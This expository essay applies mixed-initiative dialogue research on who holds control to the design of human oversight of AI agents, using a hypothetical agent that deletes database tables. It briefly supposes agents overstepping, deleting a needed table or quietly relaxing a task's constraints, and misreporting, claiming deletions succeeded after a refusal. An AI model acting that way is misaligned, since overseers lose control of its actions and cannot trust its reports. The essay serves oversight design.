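# Control-transfer rules from mixed-initiative dialogue and their use in overseeing AI agents

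## What mixed-initiative dialogue and the oversight of AI agents have in common

Mixed-initiative dialogue is conversation in which the lead can pass back and forth between the parties. Most conversation between people works this way, but when people and computers talk, often one side has asked the questions and the other has answered them. Researchers in computational linguistics wanted something closer to human conversation, and in the late 1980s and the 1990s some of them wrote explicit rules for determining who is leading after each utterance.

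An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Its overseer, the person responsible for watching, correcting and stopping it, has a problem that seems similar to the linguists' problem. Someone has to write down when the agent should continue by itself and when it should hand the decision back. The dialogue rules may help because they already describe how control passes between two parties working on a shared task.

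### Who leads a conversation

*Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) compares two phone calls to an automated pizza service. In the first call, the system leads throughout by asking for the size, then the topping, then the crust, and the caller answers each question. In the second, the system asks what size of pizza the caller would like, but the caller briefly takes the lead by asking for a sausage pizza. The system accepts the topping, asks about the size again, and later skips its question about toppings because it already has the answer.

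They write such exchanges as pairs, with I for the party who has the initiative and R for the party who responds. A plain question and answer is (Is Rc), meaning the system initiates and the caller responds. The sausage order is (Is (Ic Rs) Rc), because the caller's own move and the system's "Okay, sausage" come between the system's question and the caller's answer to it.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also cite Novick and Sutton's condition that the out-of-turn move must be unanticipated. Speakers who alternate in a fixed order therefore do not have mixed initiative. An agent that halts at a fixed checkpoint and waits for a yes or a no is alternating on a schedule, so an approval prompt does not by itself make an exchange mixed-initiative. The exchange becomes mixed-initiative if the person responds with an unanticipated question instead, such as "why is that one on the list?"

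The term "mixed-initiative" comes from teaching software. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace its first known use to Jaime Carbonell in 1970. Carbonell had built SCHOLAR, which taught South American geography by conversation. Conventional teaching programs of the time worked through frames of text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had typed in beforehand. SCHOLAR kept its facts in a network of linked concepts, separate from the procedures for asking and answering, so it could use a stored fact to ask the student a question or to answer one.

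*Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Collins, 1974) includes a transcript from a later version of SCHOLAR that shows what this allowed. SCHOLAR asks a high-school student for the capital of Chile. Instead of answering, the student asks for some cities in Chile. SCHOLAR lists eight, starting with Santiago, and invites the student to answer the earlier question or ask a new one. The student types "Santiago". Collins notes in the margin that the student got some help without asking SCHOLAR's question directly.

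Collins also tested whether any of this improved learning. Three experiments, with eight students in each, compared the tutorial version of SCHOLAR with one that presented blocks of facts and then tested the student on them. In the first two, only the tutorial version let students ask questions, and students learned significantly more from it. But Collins attributed most of the gain to going over the material a second time in greater depth, and only a little to the students' freedom to ask questions. These were small experiments on a narrow subject, but they are a reason not to assume that letting both sides lead improves results in general. The case for letting a person interrupt an agent is more specific, because interrupting gives the person a chance to stop a mistake before it does damage.

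### Having the turn and having control

Traum (1997), in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, uses chess to explain how speaking differs from leading. Chess players strictly alternate turns, but they say one side has the tempo when it can use its move for its own plans while the other has to react. A player in check, for example, has the turn but must use it to get out of check. Someone who has just been asked a direct question is in a similar position. For freer conversation, where a turn can include several utterances, Traum's test is whether a speaker will only respond to the other party or will also pursue their own objectives.

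Linguists call the conversational lead at a given moment "control". In *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (1988), Whittaker and Stenton published the rules that assign control based on the type of each utterance: an assertion, a command, a question, or an empty prompt such as "OK". They found that these types, unlike cue words, predicted when control would shift.

Two years later, Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied the rules to 1,862 turns of recorded conversation. In one excerpt, an expert on a software support line is explaining where some items have moved. The client takes a turn to say "That's right", but this adds nothing, so control stays with the expert. The expert then says "Yeah", which also adds nothing, so control passes to the client, who begins to list what is on the machine. During the list, the expert speaks three more times ("Right",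 "OK um", "Right") without holding control.

The person doing the work can be different from the person controlling the conversation. In some of the recordings, an expert instructed an apprentice who was putting together a plastic water pump, and the expert held control for most of the conversation. An agent working on a person's instructions can be in the apprentice's position, doing the work while the person leads.

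Walker and Whittaker note that a listener can seize control at any point, so whoever has control seems to have it because the other party allows it. They also treat silence as informative: participants ought to interrupt when they see something false, ambiguous or unworkable, so if nobody interrupts, the two presumably agree. This is reasonable on the telephone, where both people are present and listening and the talk is slow enough for either to break in. But an agent may issue commands faster than anyone reads them, and its overseer may be away, so the overseer's silence may mean agreement or only that nobody is watching.

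### Who may take the lead

Later writers extended the term well beyond turns of speech, and they disagree on how far. The essay collection *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* placed it in a late-1990s debate over whether software agents should automate everything a user needed or leave the decisions to the user. In James Allen's definition, which Jiang and Arkin quote, each party contributes what it does best, and the parties negotiate their roles as the problem unfolds. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) similarly defines it as an arrangement in which human and AI can both initiate actions and share control according to context and capability, with no fixed assignment in advance.

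Jiang and Arkin call an initiative mixed only when each member of the team has the authority to step in and seize it from the other. They complain that many supposedly mixed-initiative robots are one-sided, because the human can take over from the robot but never the reverse.

Much recent work is deliberately one-sided in this way. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat tool in which the AI suggests ways to reorganise the material it is working from, and a suggestion takes effect only when the user approves it. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes mixed-initiative designs for oversight in which the system makes a proposal, a person decides on it, and the design specifies which of them has authority at each stage. Neither arrangement is fully mixed by Jiang and Arkin's standard. But the one-sidedness is desirable for an agent with access to a company's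 systems, because an overseer will usually want the agent to report problems unprompted and will not want it to grant itself permission.

### Agents, tool calls and fourteen tables

A language model on its own produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured message that names the tool and supplies the inputs, such as a database query to run. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes another call or a closing message to the user. The software can wait for a person's answer before executing a call, so developers can enforce a rule such as "ask before deleting" instead of relying on the model to follow it.

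In a hypothetical case, a person asks an agent to remove the unused tables from a company database. The agent lists the tables, looks for signs of use, and finds 14 that seem unused, but a billing job reads one of them every night. Looking for unused tables is harmless because it changes nothing, but deleting one destroys its contents, which can be recovered only if somebody kept a backup.

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) lists several roles for people in systems like this: supplying information and clarifications, giving feedback on the agent's output, and taking control when the stakes are high or the matter is sensitive. There are three usual arrangements for deciding whether an action goes ahead, and the 14 tables differ depending on which is used.

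The overseer can approve every action. The software stops the agent before each deletion and shows an approval request, a question about whether the agent may take that particular action. Thirteen of the 14 requests should be approved, but the one for the billing table looks like the others unless it includes information about the nightly job. By about the tenth request, the overseer may well be approving them without reading.

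The overseer can instead approve a plan, with the agent presenting all 14 names together and asking once. This is far less tiresome and lets the person see the job as a whole, but its value depends on what the plan contains, and a bare list of names gives the person almost nothing to judge by. The agent may also come across the billing job after the person has approved the plan and half of the tables are gone. The person approved the table by name, without knowing what the agent has since learned about it.

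Under the last arrangement, the agent proceeds without asking, and the overseer watches and steps in if something looks wrong. That can work for slow tasks with visible errors. But a deletion may take less than a second, and in this case nothing visible goes wrong until the billing job runs that night, when the overseer has probably gone home.

### Whether the lead can settle who may act

There are good reasons to try using dialogue rules about who holds the lead to decide when an agent may act alone. The rules are explicit and need only the transcript, so anyone can check the results. They also account for how people constantly give and take the lead in passing, which approval prompts miss. The difficulty arises when the person with the database reads the list of 14 tables and types "OK". As a conversational move, "OK" leaves the lead with the agent, but the type of utterance does not obviously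 settle whether the person has also permitted 14 deletions.

Modern systems that let the lead move freely tend to assign it by capability. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that negotiates with a person over who does which step of a task. Its planner estimates how long each step would take the robot, with an allowance for failure, and how long it would take the person. It then multiplies the person's time by a factor that reflects the higher value of human effort, and divides the result by the probability that the person will agree to help. If a step would take the person 20 units of time, human effort counts double, and the person agrees half the time, the person's weighted time is 20 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = 80. In the simplest case, the robot does the step itself unless its own expected time is above 80. The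 planner treats the person's requests in conversation as constraints. If it cannot satisfy them all, it drops the most recent one and the robot explains what it cannot do.

In trials with 18 participants, this raised the success rate by 50% over a baseline that relied on a language model alone, and more than three-quarters of the participants preferred it. The calculation considers how well the robot can do a step and how willing the person is to help, but has no separate term for whether the robot is allowed to do it. The rule seems sensible for sharing out chores, but it would assign the database agent all 14 deletions, because the agent is faster at every one. Only a preference the person had stated could keep the agent away from the billing table, and a person who has never heard of the billing job would have no reason to state one.

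The most direct current proposal for agents is *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), part of a report on agentic AI by the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS) research community. Mirsky and colleagues observe that users often specify the result they want but are much vaguer about who has authority over which decisions. Their example is a personal assistant that may reschedule a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting without asking. It stops being useful if it asks too often and oversteps if it asks too rarely. They add that passing a decision to a person achieves nothing when that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

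One proposal is to use existing mechanisms for transferring control to govern when an agent acts, requests information, seeks authorization or returns control. To be useful, the models behind these mechanisms would have to handle uncertainty about what a tool will do, whether the action is reversible, what permissions the agent has and whether the person is available. Users should also be able to limit an agent's tools, resources and scope without specifying every action.

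Mirsky and colleagues propose these mechanisms but report no trial of them. The mechanisms come from adjustable autonomy, the study of when a system should decide for itself and when it should pass the decision to someone else. They do not come from the utterance rules. Their paper's bibliography includes Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, but neither of the papers in which Whittaker and colleagues set out and tested the rules for control.

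Nobody seems to have published a study that applies control-transfer rules to people overseeing agents. The closest work is *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a framework for evaluating how people and agents work together. It includes a prompt that has a language model judge, yes or no, whether the speaker of a single utterance is taking the initiative. Proposing an action for the others to perform, giving concrete information and asking a concrete question all count, but saying "Right, okay" does not. These judgements do not track who holds control from one message to the next or affect whether a pending action may go ahead.

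## Separate leading the talk, leading the task and having the authority to act

A person who types "OK" under the list of 14 tables might mean that the agent should carry on talking, that its plan is right, or that it may delete the tables. The word "control" covers all three, so anyone writing a handoff rule has to say which one it governs.

### An adviser's possible answers

Chu-Carroll and Brown argued in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997) that earlier researchers, including Whittaker and Stenton, had tracked a single lead when they should have tracked two. In their example, a student wants to take a course in natural language processing (NLP) to satisfy a seminar requirement, and asks an adviser who teaches it. The adviser could answer that Dr. Smith does. She could instead say that the student can't take NLP without having taken AI. Or she could say this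 and also recommend taking distributed programming for the requirement and sitting in on NLP.

If the adviser only names Dr. Smith, she is answering a question and the student keeps the lead. A model with a single lead assigns it to the adviser in the other two cases, so it doesn't capture the difference between them. That difference is large for the student, who still has to find a new plan in one case and has just received one in the other.

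Chu-Carroll and Brown's solution is to separate task initiative from dialogue initiative. A speaker has the task initiative when their utterances directly propose actions for the parties to perform. The action can be part of the job itself, like sending an engine to Corning, or can organise the work, like choosing which problem to look at first. A speaker has the dialogue initiative when they take the lead in the conversation to establish a shared belief, for example about a fact or whether a proposal would work. Someone who objects that a route is blocked because another engine is on the track takes only the dialogue initiative.

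Taking the task initiative also means taking the dialogue initiative, because proposing an action is an attempt to establish a shared belief that the parties should adopt it. An adviser who only corrects the student's plan takes just the dialogue initiative, while one who also proposes another plan takes both. In the database case, an agent that reports the nightly billing job is only correcting a belief. If it adds that it will keep the billing table and delete the other 13, it is also leading the task. An overseer could reasonably want corrections at any time but new plans only in some circumstances.

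### How often the two leads separate

To see how often this matters, Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns from TRAINS91, a collection of conversations in which two people planned railway shipments, one acting as the manager and the other as a computer planning system.

| | Manager leads the task | System leads the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager leads the talk | 727 (69.8%) | 4 (0.4%) |
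| System leads the talk | 274 (26.3%) | 37 (3.5%) |

One party led the talk while the other led the task in 278 turns, or about a quarter of the total. The system led the talk in 311 turns but led the task in only 37 of them, so assuming that it led the task whenever it led the talk would have been wrong 88% of the time.

These proportions partly reflect how the researchers set up the conversations. Traum divides the railway task into specifying the goal, proposing a plan and verifying it. Only the user knew the goal, and only the system knew details such as travel times and obstacles, so the user naturally led the first phase and the system the last. The instructions, rather than the task itself, gave the user the lead in proposing the plan.

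The figures are quite different in other collections. In 332 turns of airline booking, the travel agent led the task in 58.4% and the talk in 58.1%. In 320 turns from a map exercise, the person giving instructions led the task in every turn, but the person following them led the talk in 43. Chu-Carroll and Brown's coders agreed less about who led the task than about who led the talk, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

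Instructions to an agent can settle who leads the task while still letting the lead in the talk pass between the agent and a person. Agents often write the plan while a person checks it. When the person questions the plan, they lead the talk while the agent leads the task. This situation matters most for oversight, but the equivalent cell in the table of railway data contains only four turns.

### Other divisions, and degrees of initiative

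Pamela Jordan and Barbara Di Eugenio made a similar division in the same year, independently of Chu-Carroll and Brown, but they call the lead in the dialogue "control" and keep "initiative" for the lead in solving the problem. Readers who see that an agent "has the initiative" therefore need to know which definition the writer is using.

Core, Moore and Zinn (2001), in *Initiative Management for Tutorial Dialogue*, list some of the actions by which a speaker takes the task initiative on Jordan and Di Eugenio's account, including proposing a solution, reconstructing an earlier proposal and relaxing a constraint on the problem. A relaxed constraint is easy to miss in an agent's messages. Suppose a person asked for tables that nobody had used for a year, and the agent searched for tables that nobody had used for three months. The agent has changed the task considerably before proposing to delete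 anything.

The lecture slides *Initiative* also conclude from Jordan and Di Eugenio that a lack of initiative at the problem-solving level amounts to an impasse. A person and an agent could keep acknowledging each other's messages, with the conversational lead passing back and forth, while neither proposed a next step. A log of only the conversational lead would not show that they were stuck.

Core and colleagues were planning a computer tutor and wanted one more category, pedagogical initiative, for the lead in deciding what the student should learn and how. In one of their recorded lessons, the tutor asks for the voltage in a circuit, and the student responds by asking how to work out the resistance. The tutor tells the student to answer first and promises to return to the other question. They code the student as taking the lead in the dialogue, the task and the learning, and the tutor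 as then taking back all three. This was work in progress without results, but it is a precedent for adding a category when the existing ones miss something important in a particular setting.

Initiative can also come in degrees. Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, credit this idea to Robin Cohen and colleagues, who treated a command ("Let's talk about cats") as showing stronger initiative than a suggestion ("Maybe we should talk about cats"). Hardy and colleagues add that the degree depends on context. "I love dogs" shows more initiative as an answer to "What would you like to talk about?" than to "What's your favorite animal?", because the second question sets the topic.

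Their own scale rates a chatbot user's initiative as none, low, medium, high or abrupt. Someone who answers yes or no to a yes-or-no question shows no initiative, since they are choosing between two options that the bot has defined. An overseer who clicks "approve" is in the same position, even though that click may be the most consequential thing they do all day.

The strength of an utterance is therefore a poor guide to how much it should bind the agent. Hardy and colleagues note that people generally prefer questions to commands when they make requests, so an overseer might well write "Should we maybe keep the billing one?" and mean it as an instruction. An agent that announces "I'm deleting these now" does not gain the right to delete them, however forceful the wording.

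### Permission to act and the power to stop

When the adviser says "You can't take NLP", she may be reporting a rule she has no power to change or refusing a request she could have granted. She takes the dialogue initiative either way, and the two kinds of initiative don't distinguish these cases. When she recommends distributed programming, she leads both the talk and the task, but the student still decides whether to enrol.

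Authority is the right to decide whether an action may be carried out. Some dialogue systems had rules about permission, but these concerned talking. Core and colleagues describe a database system by Litman and Pan with three policies, under which users could take the lead at any time, only when the system allowed it, or never. The system took the lead when it had trouble understanding the user's speech. Letting the system control when users can lead may be sensible for a telephone service, but an overseer should not need an agent's permission to object.

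The power to stop an action is also separate from the right to decide on it. A night operator may be able to shut down the agent's process but have no right to decide which tables the company keeps. The head of the billing department may have that right but no access to the machine. If a handoff rule names the department head as the overseer but lets only the operator halt the agent, they will need to reach each other quickly.

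Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, covers both the authority to overrule a system and the ability to stop it. High-risk systems include certain listed uses and certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on such output too much. They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

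None of these abilities depends on who is leading the conversation or requires the system to wait for permission before every action. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* adds that, under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must choose overseers who have competence, training and authority. Its example is a recruiting tool whose users can override every automatic rejection.

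These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. An agent that tidies a company's database would probably not count as high-risk for that reason alone, but the list of abilities is still a useful check on its design.

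### Four messages from the database case

The table below applies these distinctions to four messages in the hypothetical database case. The coding is illustrative and does not come from a study. The person has authority over the deletions throughout, so the fourth column shows what they have done with it.

| Message | Leads the talk | Leads the task | Has the person permitted the deletions? | Can the person stop them? |
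| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person asks the agent to remove the unused tables | Person | Person | In general terms, with no table named | Yes, nothing has started |
| The agent lists 14 tables and proposes deleting them all | Agent | Agent | Not these 14 specifically | Yes, if the software waits for approval |
| The person types "OK" | Agent | Agent | Unclear | Only if the software provides a way |
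| During the deletions, the person asks which jobs read the billing table | Person | Agent | No change | Only if the software provides a way |

Chu-Carroll and Brown would count the "OK" in the third message as a prompt, which signals that the hearer should take both leads. The agent then leads the talk and the task as securely as it can, even though its permission to delete is most doubtful at this point. A developer who treated the two leads as permission would have the agent start deleting here.

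The last message shows the opposite problem. The person has taken the lead in the conversation and is asking the right question, but asking it doesn't stop anything. If the software keeps executing calls while the agent composes its answer, the billing table may be gone before the answer arrives. A designer could make any question from the overseer pause the pending actions. This would delay the work needlessly when the question was idle, but it would let the person affect the task by leading the conversation.

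### Keeping authority or delegating it

One design lets both kinds of initiative pass freely between the person and the agent, but gives only the person authority over every consequential action. The agent can object, warn or propose whenever it has a reason to, because doing so doesn't change the database. Jiang and Arkin would call this arrangement one-sided, but only the authority is one-sided, since either party can still lead the conversation.

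Traum describes the TRAINS-93 planning system, which ranked its obligations to the user above its own goals and so gave up the lead in the conversation whenever the user tried to take it. When it owed the user no response, it took the lead and pursued its goals. Traum contrasts it with a system by Smith and Hipp that fixed the lead in advance. In its directive mode, that system ignored what the user had asked, so its replies often made little sense.

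The weakness of this design is that a person can keep all the authority and contribute very little to the decision. If the agent chooses the tables, writes the plan and frames the question, the person can only answer yes or no, but remains formally responsible for a plan they had no part in making.

The alternative is to delegate authority for whole classes of action. For example, the assistant that Mirsky and colleagues describe may move a routine appointment but must ask before cancelling an important meeting. Delegation saves the person's attention for the decisions that need it and lets work continue while they are away. The person can also withdraw the authority later.

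But someone has to decide which class an action belongs to. If the rule is "the agent may delete unused tables", the agent decides how far its own authority extends each time it judges whether a table is unused. If it mistook the billing table for an unused one, it would delete it, believing it had permission. A rule is safer if software can check its terms without relying on the agent's judgement, for example "the agent may archive a table that no job has read for 90 days". The billing table would then be protected because the nightly job reads it, provided that the logs recorded those reads.

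When a person delegates, they also no longer see each action beforehand, so they depend on being able to stop or reverse it. A fast deletion with no backup can't be stopped or reversed, so the only effective form of authority over it is permission in advance. This is a strong reason to decide what to delegate by whether it can be reversed. The agent could archive tables by itself but ask before permanently deleting any, naming each one. If the logs are incomplete, even archiving could make the billing job fail that night, and somebody would have to restore its table in the morning.

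## Work out who holds control after each message

An agent that may archive tables by itself but needs permission to delete them will eventually ask, "May I delete them?" The person's reply decides whether the deletion happens and also affects who leads the conversation afterwards. Whittaker and Stenton's rules are meant to determine only who leads. To apply them by hand, a reader needs only the transcript and a judgement about what each utterance is for.

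### Four types of utterance

Whittaker and Stenton sort utterances into four types, and the type determines who has control once the speaker has finished.

| Type | What it covers | Who has control | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assertion | Statements of fact, including "yes" or "no" as an answer | The speaker | Not the speaker, if the assertion responds to a question |
| Command | Anything meant to make the other party act | The speaker | None |
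| Question | Anything meant to get information from the other party | The speaker | Not the speaker, if it directly follows the other party's question or command |
| Prompt | Utterances with no content of their own, such as "Uhu" | The listener | None |

A message's type depends on what the speaker is trying to do, not on its grammar. An expert who says "What I would do if I were you is to relink X" is giving a command, because he wants the client to relink X. Someone who repeats or rewords what they have just heard is asking a question, because the other party now has to confirm or deny it. By this standard, an agent that writes "So you want to remove everything nobody has read for a year" is asking a question, even though the sentence has no question mark.

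The exceptions exist because a person who responds is following someone else's lead. A question that comes straight after another question or a command is normally an attempt to clarify it, so Whittaker and Stenton treat it as prompted by the first speaker. Commands have no exception, so a person who responds to a question with a command always takes control.

If a turn contains several utterances, only the last one determines the turn's type. "OK. Which tables are they?" is a prompt followed by a question, so the whole turn is a question. This makes an agent's long messages easy to classify, but it ignores everything before the last utterance, so a three-page report that ends with "Shall I continue?" is classified as a question.

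### A support call, turn by turn

In one of the recorded calls, an expert tells a client how to restore a disc. "TF" seems to be a program for copying files. Whittaker and Stenton identify who controls each turn, and the types below follow from their definitions.

| Turn | What happens | Type | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The expert says "OK" and tells the client to initialise the disc | Command | Expert |
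| 2 | The client says "Right" | Prompt | Expert |
| 3 | The expert tells him to "TF it back" | Command | Expert |
| 4 | The client says "Right" | Prompt | Expert |
| 5 | The expert asks whether he ran TF with the verify option | Question | Expert |
| 6 | The client says that he did | Assertion, in answer | Expert |
| 7 | The expert says that this is his recommendation and that it will produce a consistent set of files | Assertion | Expert |
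| 8 | The client says "Right" and starts to repeat the advice about initialising | Question | Client |

The "OK" in turn 1 makes no difference because a command follows it. In turn 6 the client supplies a fact, but only because the expert asked for it. Turn 8 is a paraphrase, which counts as a question, and it comes after an assertion, so the client takes control.

Turn 7 is hard to label. It mentions a recommendation, so a coder could reasonably label it another command. Turn 8 would then be a question after a command, and control would stay with the expert. A disagreement about one label can therefore change who is coded as having control.

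Whittaker and Stenton also mark turn 7 as the point where the expert gives up control, since he is summing up and has nothing to add. The rules can't be used to detect this, because a summary is an assertion, and the speaker of an assertion keeps control. They found the summaries by looking at what came just before each shift. Software that applied the rules to an agent's log would therefore find the shifts, but someone would still have to read the messages to find out whether the agent had offered control or the person had taken it.

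### How control shifted in four calls

The study covered four telephone calls between clients and a software expert, totaling 450 turns. Control passed from one speaker to the other 56 times and stayed with one person for an average of 8.03 turns.

Of the 56 shifts, 21 (38%) came after the person in control uttered a prompt. Walker and Whittaker later called this kind of shift an abdication. Another 15 (27%) came after the person in control repeated something or summed up. In one call, the client says that some routines "are filed as DS", the expert confirms it, the client says "DS" again, and the expert moves on to something else.

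The other 20 shifts (36%) were interruptions, in which one party took the lead without any sign that the other was offering it. The term does not imply talking over someone. In six, the client contradicted the expert or supplied a fact he seemed to lack. In eight, the expert took the lead after a client's correction or objection. In the remaining six, one of them asked for clarification.

Cue words such as "so", "but" and "now" were unreliable signs of a control shift in these calls, although some earlier theories held that they mark the boundaries within a conversation. They accompanied 21 of the 35 shifts that were interruptions or followed a repetition or summary, but also appeared 19 times with no shift. Anyone relying on them would have missed 14 of those shifts, and nearly half of the shifts they identified would have been false alarms.

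The prompt rule gives control to the listener, so a shift after the controller's prompt happens partly by definition and is weaker evidence for utterance types than it looks. How the speakers behaved is better evidence. None of them used a prompt, repetition or summary as a signal and then carried on. Listeners failed to take up the offer of control only three times, and each time a long pause followed.

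Speakers sometimes said "OK" and continued without a break in intonation. Whittaker and Stenton took this to mean that the "OK" was only the start of the next remark. Typed messages have no intonation, so if a person types "OK", presses Enter and then types "but not the billing table", an agent could start deleting between the two messages.

Five judges also decided whether each shift changed the subject. The subject stayed the same in 90% of interruptions, 57% of shifts after prompts, and 67% of shifts after repetitions or summaries. If people treat agents in the same way, an overseer who interrupts is probably talking about what the agent is doing at that moment.

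Each call also had a turning point. The client led more of the turns before it, and the expert led more of the turns after it. In the fourth call, the client led 21 turns and the expert 6 before the turning point, while the client led none and the expert 5 after it. Whittaker and Stenton suspected that this pattern was specific to diagnosing faults, and they called the study exploratory. Four calls about one kind of problem, all between men, give little basis for generalising. Whittaker and Stenton also did not report checking whether other coders would assign the same utterance types.

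Core, Moore and Zinn, in *The Role of Initiative in Tutorial Dialogue*, later ran such a check on typed tutoring sessions. They wrote the rules as a few lines of if-then code and had software guess each turn's type. A question mark usually indicated a question, and an opening verb usually indicated a command. A list of common words caught most prompts, and the software labelled everything else an assertion. People then corrected the guesses. Two annotators labelled the same 757 examples and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. So people can apply the types consistently to typed messages, although coders who agree can still both be wrong about who is leading.

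### Replies to "May I delete them?"

Suppose the agent reports that it has found 14 unused tables, without naming them, and the person types "OK". The agent can't tell what this permits, so it asks, "May I delete them?" The agent has control when it asks because its question follows a prompt, the person's "OK".

If the person types "yes" or "no", the reply is an assertion that answers a question, so control stays with the agent. "OK" is a prompt, which gives control to the listener, again the agent. "Does anything still read them?" is a question directly after a question, so it counts as a request for clarification and the agent keeps control. Only a command, such as "Show me the list first", gives control to the person.

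The four replies that leave control with the agent have very different consequences for the tables, but in each one the person accepts the agent's choice of topic by saying something about deletion, which is what the agent asked about. By contrast, someone who asks for the list has given the agent a new task, and the agent now has to respond to them.

Replies that give the same permission can assign control differently. "Delete them" permits what "yes" permits, but it is a command, so the person has control afterwards. "Go ahead" is harder to classify. Walker and Whittaker treated it as a prompt in a conversation from a radio programme about money, where it invited the other speaker to go on talking. If a person types it to an agent with a deletion pending, it could start the deletion, which makes it more like a command.

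Polite phrasing can cause a similar error in software. "Could you show me the list first?" is a command under the 1988 definitions, because the person wants the agent to do something. If the agent had just asked a question, a program that relied on the question mark would label the reply as another question and leave control with the agent.

The result also depends on what the agent wrote last. In another of the radio conversations, one speaker says the maximum will be $400 on a tax return, and the other asks, "400 for the whole year?" Because this question follows an assertion, the second speaker takes control and keeps it until he gives it back with an "um hm". Similarly, a person who asks which jobs read the billing table takes control if the agent is reporting its progress, but not if it has just asked, "May I delete them?" An agent that ended every message with a question would therefore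 seem to keep control however many probing questions its overseer asked. Designers who measure control this way should watch for this flaw in the rule.

### Answers to clarifying questions

The literal reading is most awkward when the agent asks what an instruction means. The person says "Remove the unused tables", which is a command and gives them control. The agent asks whether "unused" means that nobody has read a table for a year, and because this question follows a command, the person still has control. The person answers "Yes". In Core and colleagues' code, a statement after a question always gives control to the listener, so the agent now has control because the person clarified their own order.

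The same thing happens in reverse when the person responds to the agent's question with another question. If the person asks whether anything still reads the tables, the agent keeps control. When the agent answers that a billing job does, control passes to the person, even though the person has done nothing further to take it.

Whittaker and Stenton say that the speaker who answers is not in control, but they don't say who is, so their wording can be read another way. In *Reconciling Initiative and Discourse Structure*, Strayer and Heeman leave control with whoever last showed initiative. On that reading, the person who gave an order keeps control while answering questions about it, and the agent keeps control while answering a counter-question. This version is better for agents, because a person should not have to repeat an order to stay in charge of it. Replies to "May I delete them?" are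 treated the same way on either reading, because the agent already had control when it asked.

Strayer and Heeman go further and argue that a system doesn't need to track control at all. They think control belongs to whoever opened the current part of the conversation, and that the other party can contribute without taking it. In three railway-planning conversations, they found 17 cases where the other party contributed something substantial and the next substantial contribution came within the same part. In 14 of them, the lead went back to the person who had opened that part. The sample is small and one of the authors did all the coding, but the result suggests that an agent's log should record who opened each task as well as who wrote the last message.

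The opposite problem also occurs, because some answers take the lead. Core and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked the time and offers much more than the time. They kept the simple rule anyway, because it is often hard to decide which answers go beyond the question, and they expected any refinement to introduce more errors than it removed.

Agent software can avoid some of this guesswork by having people indicate what kind of reply they are giving. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives developers a tool that lets an agent ask one to four multiple-choice questions. A developer can let the person choose an option, type a different answer, or dismiss the questions and use a separate field to write a general reply that answers none of them. Under the 1988 rules, choosing an option or typing a different answer is a response, so the person can't take control that way.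 But a person who dismisses the questions and writes "The billing team owns two of these tables" has made an assertion nobody asked for, and so takes control.

### What a refusal controls

The rules assign control to the agent after the person has just stopped 14 deletions by typing "no". This may seem wrong, because the person appears to be in control if one word from them can prevent everything the agent was about to do.

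This is right for the deletions. Anthropic's software can pause the agent indefinitely at an approval request until someone answers. Its sample program treats any input other than "y" as a refusal, so even a question like "Does anything still read them?" would block the deletion. The person has exercised authority over the action, but the rules for control cannot represent that.

But after a refusal, the agent still chooses what to do next unless the person adds an instruction. It receives the refusal and any reason the person gave, and could then propose archiving the tables, ask about 13 of them, or start on a different part of the job. Someone who only refuses can keep the database intact but can't get it tidied the way they want.

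A refusal also works only if the software enforces it. LangChain, which publishes tools for building agents, lets developers write a condition that decides which tool calls need review. The software checks the condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer requires review, the software ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the call, even if the reviewer rejected it.

LangChain also distinguishes rejecting a tool call from responding to it. Responding is meant for cases where the person supplies an answer in place of the tool. If a developer's interface sends the reviewer's "no" as a response, the deletion does not run, but the model receives the "no" as a successful result. The agent might then report that the tables were deleted.

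An "OK" button has a fixed meaning because the user can see what it applies to, provided that the request describes the action properly. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, software that requests information from a user must distinguish accepting, declining and cancelling. Clicking "OK" is therefore an explicit acceptance, whereas typing "OK" in a conversation is an empty prompt under the 1988 rules.

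The coding may still be correct, but a log can show the agent holding control at every approval request whether the person refuses every bad deletion or none. In a test described by the programmer Simon Willison, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command.

### Rewriting the plan

A person reviewing a plan can change it as well as answer, if the software allows it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the agent writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or send a message asking for changes. The agent does not carry out the plan until the user presses "Accept" or types "accept". Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which would have been more flexible but harder for users to understand.

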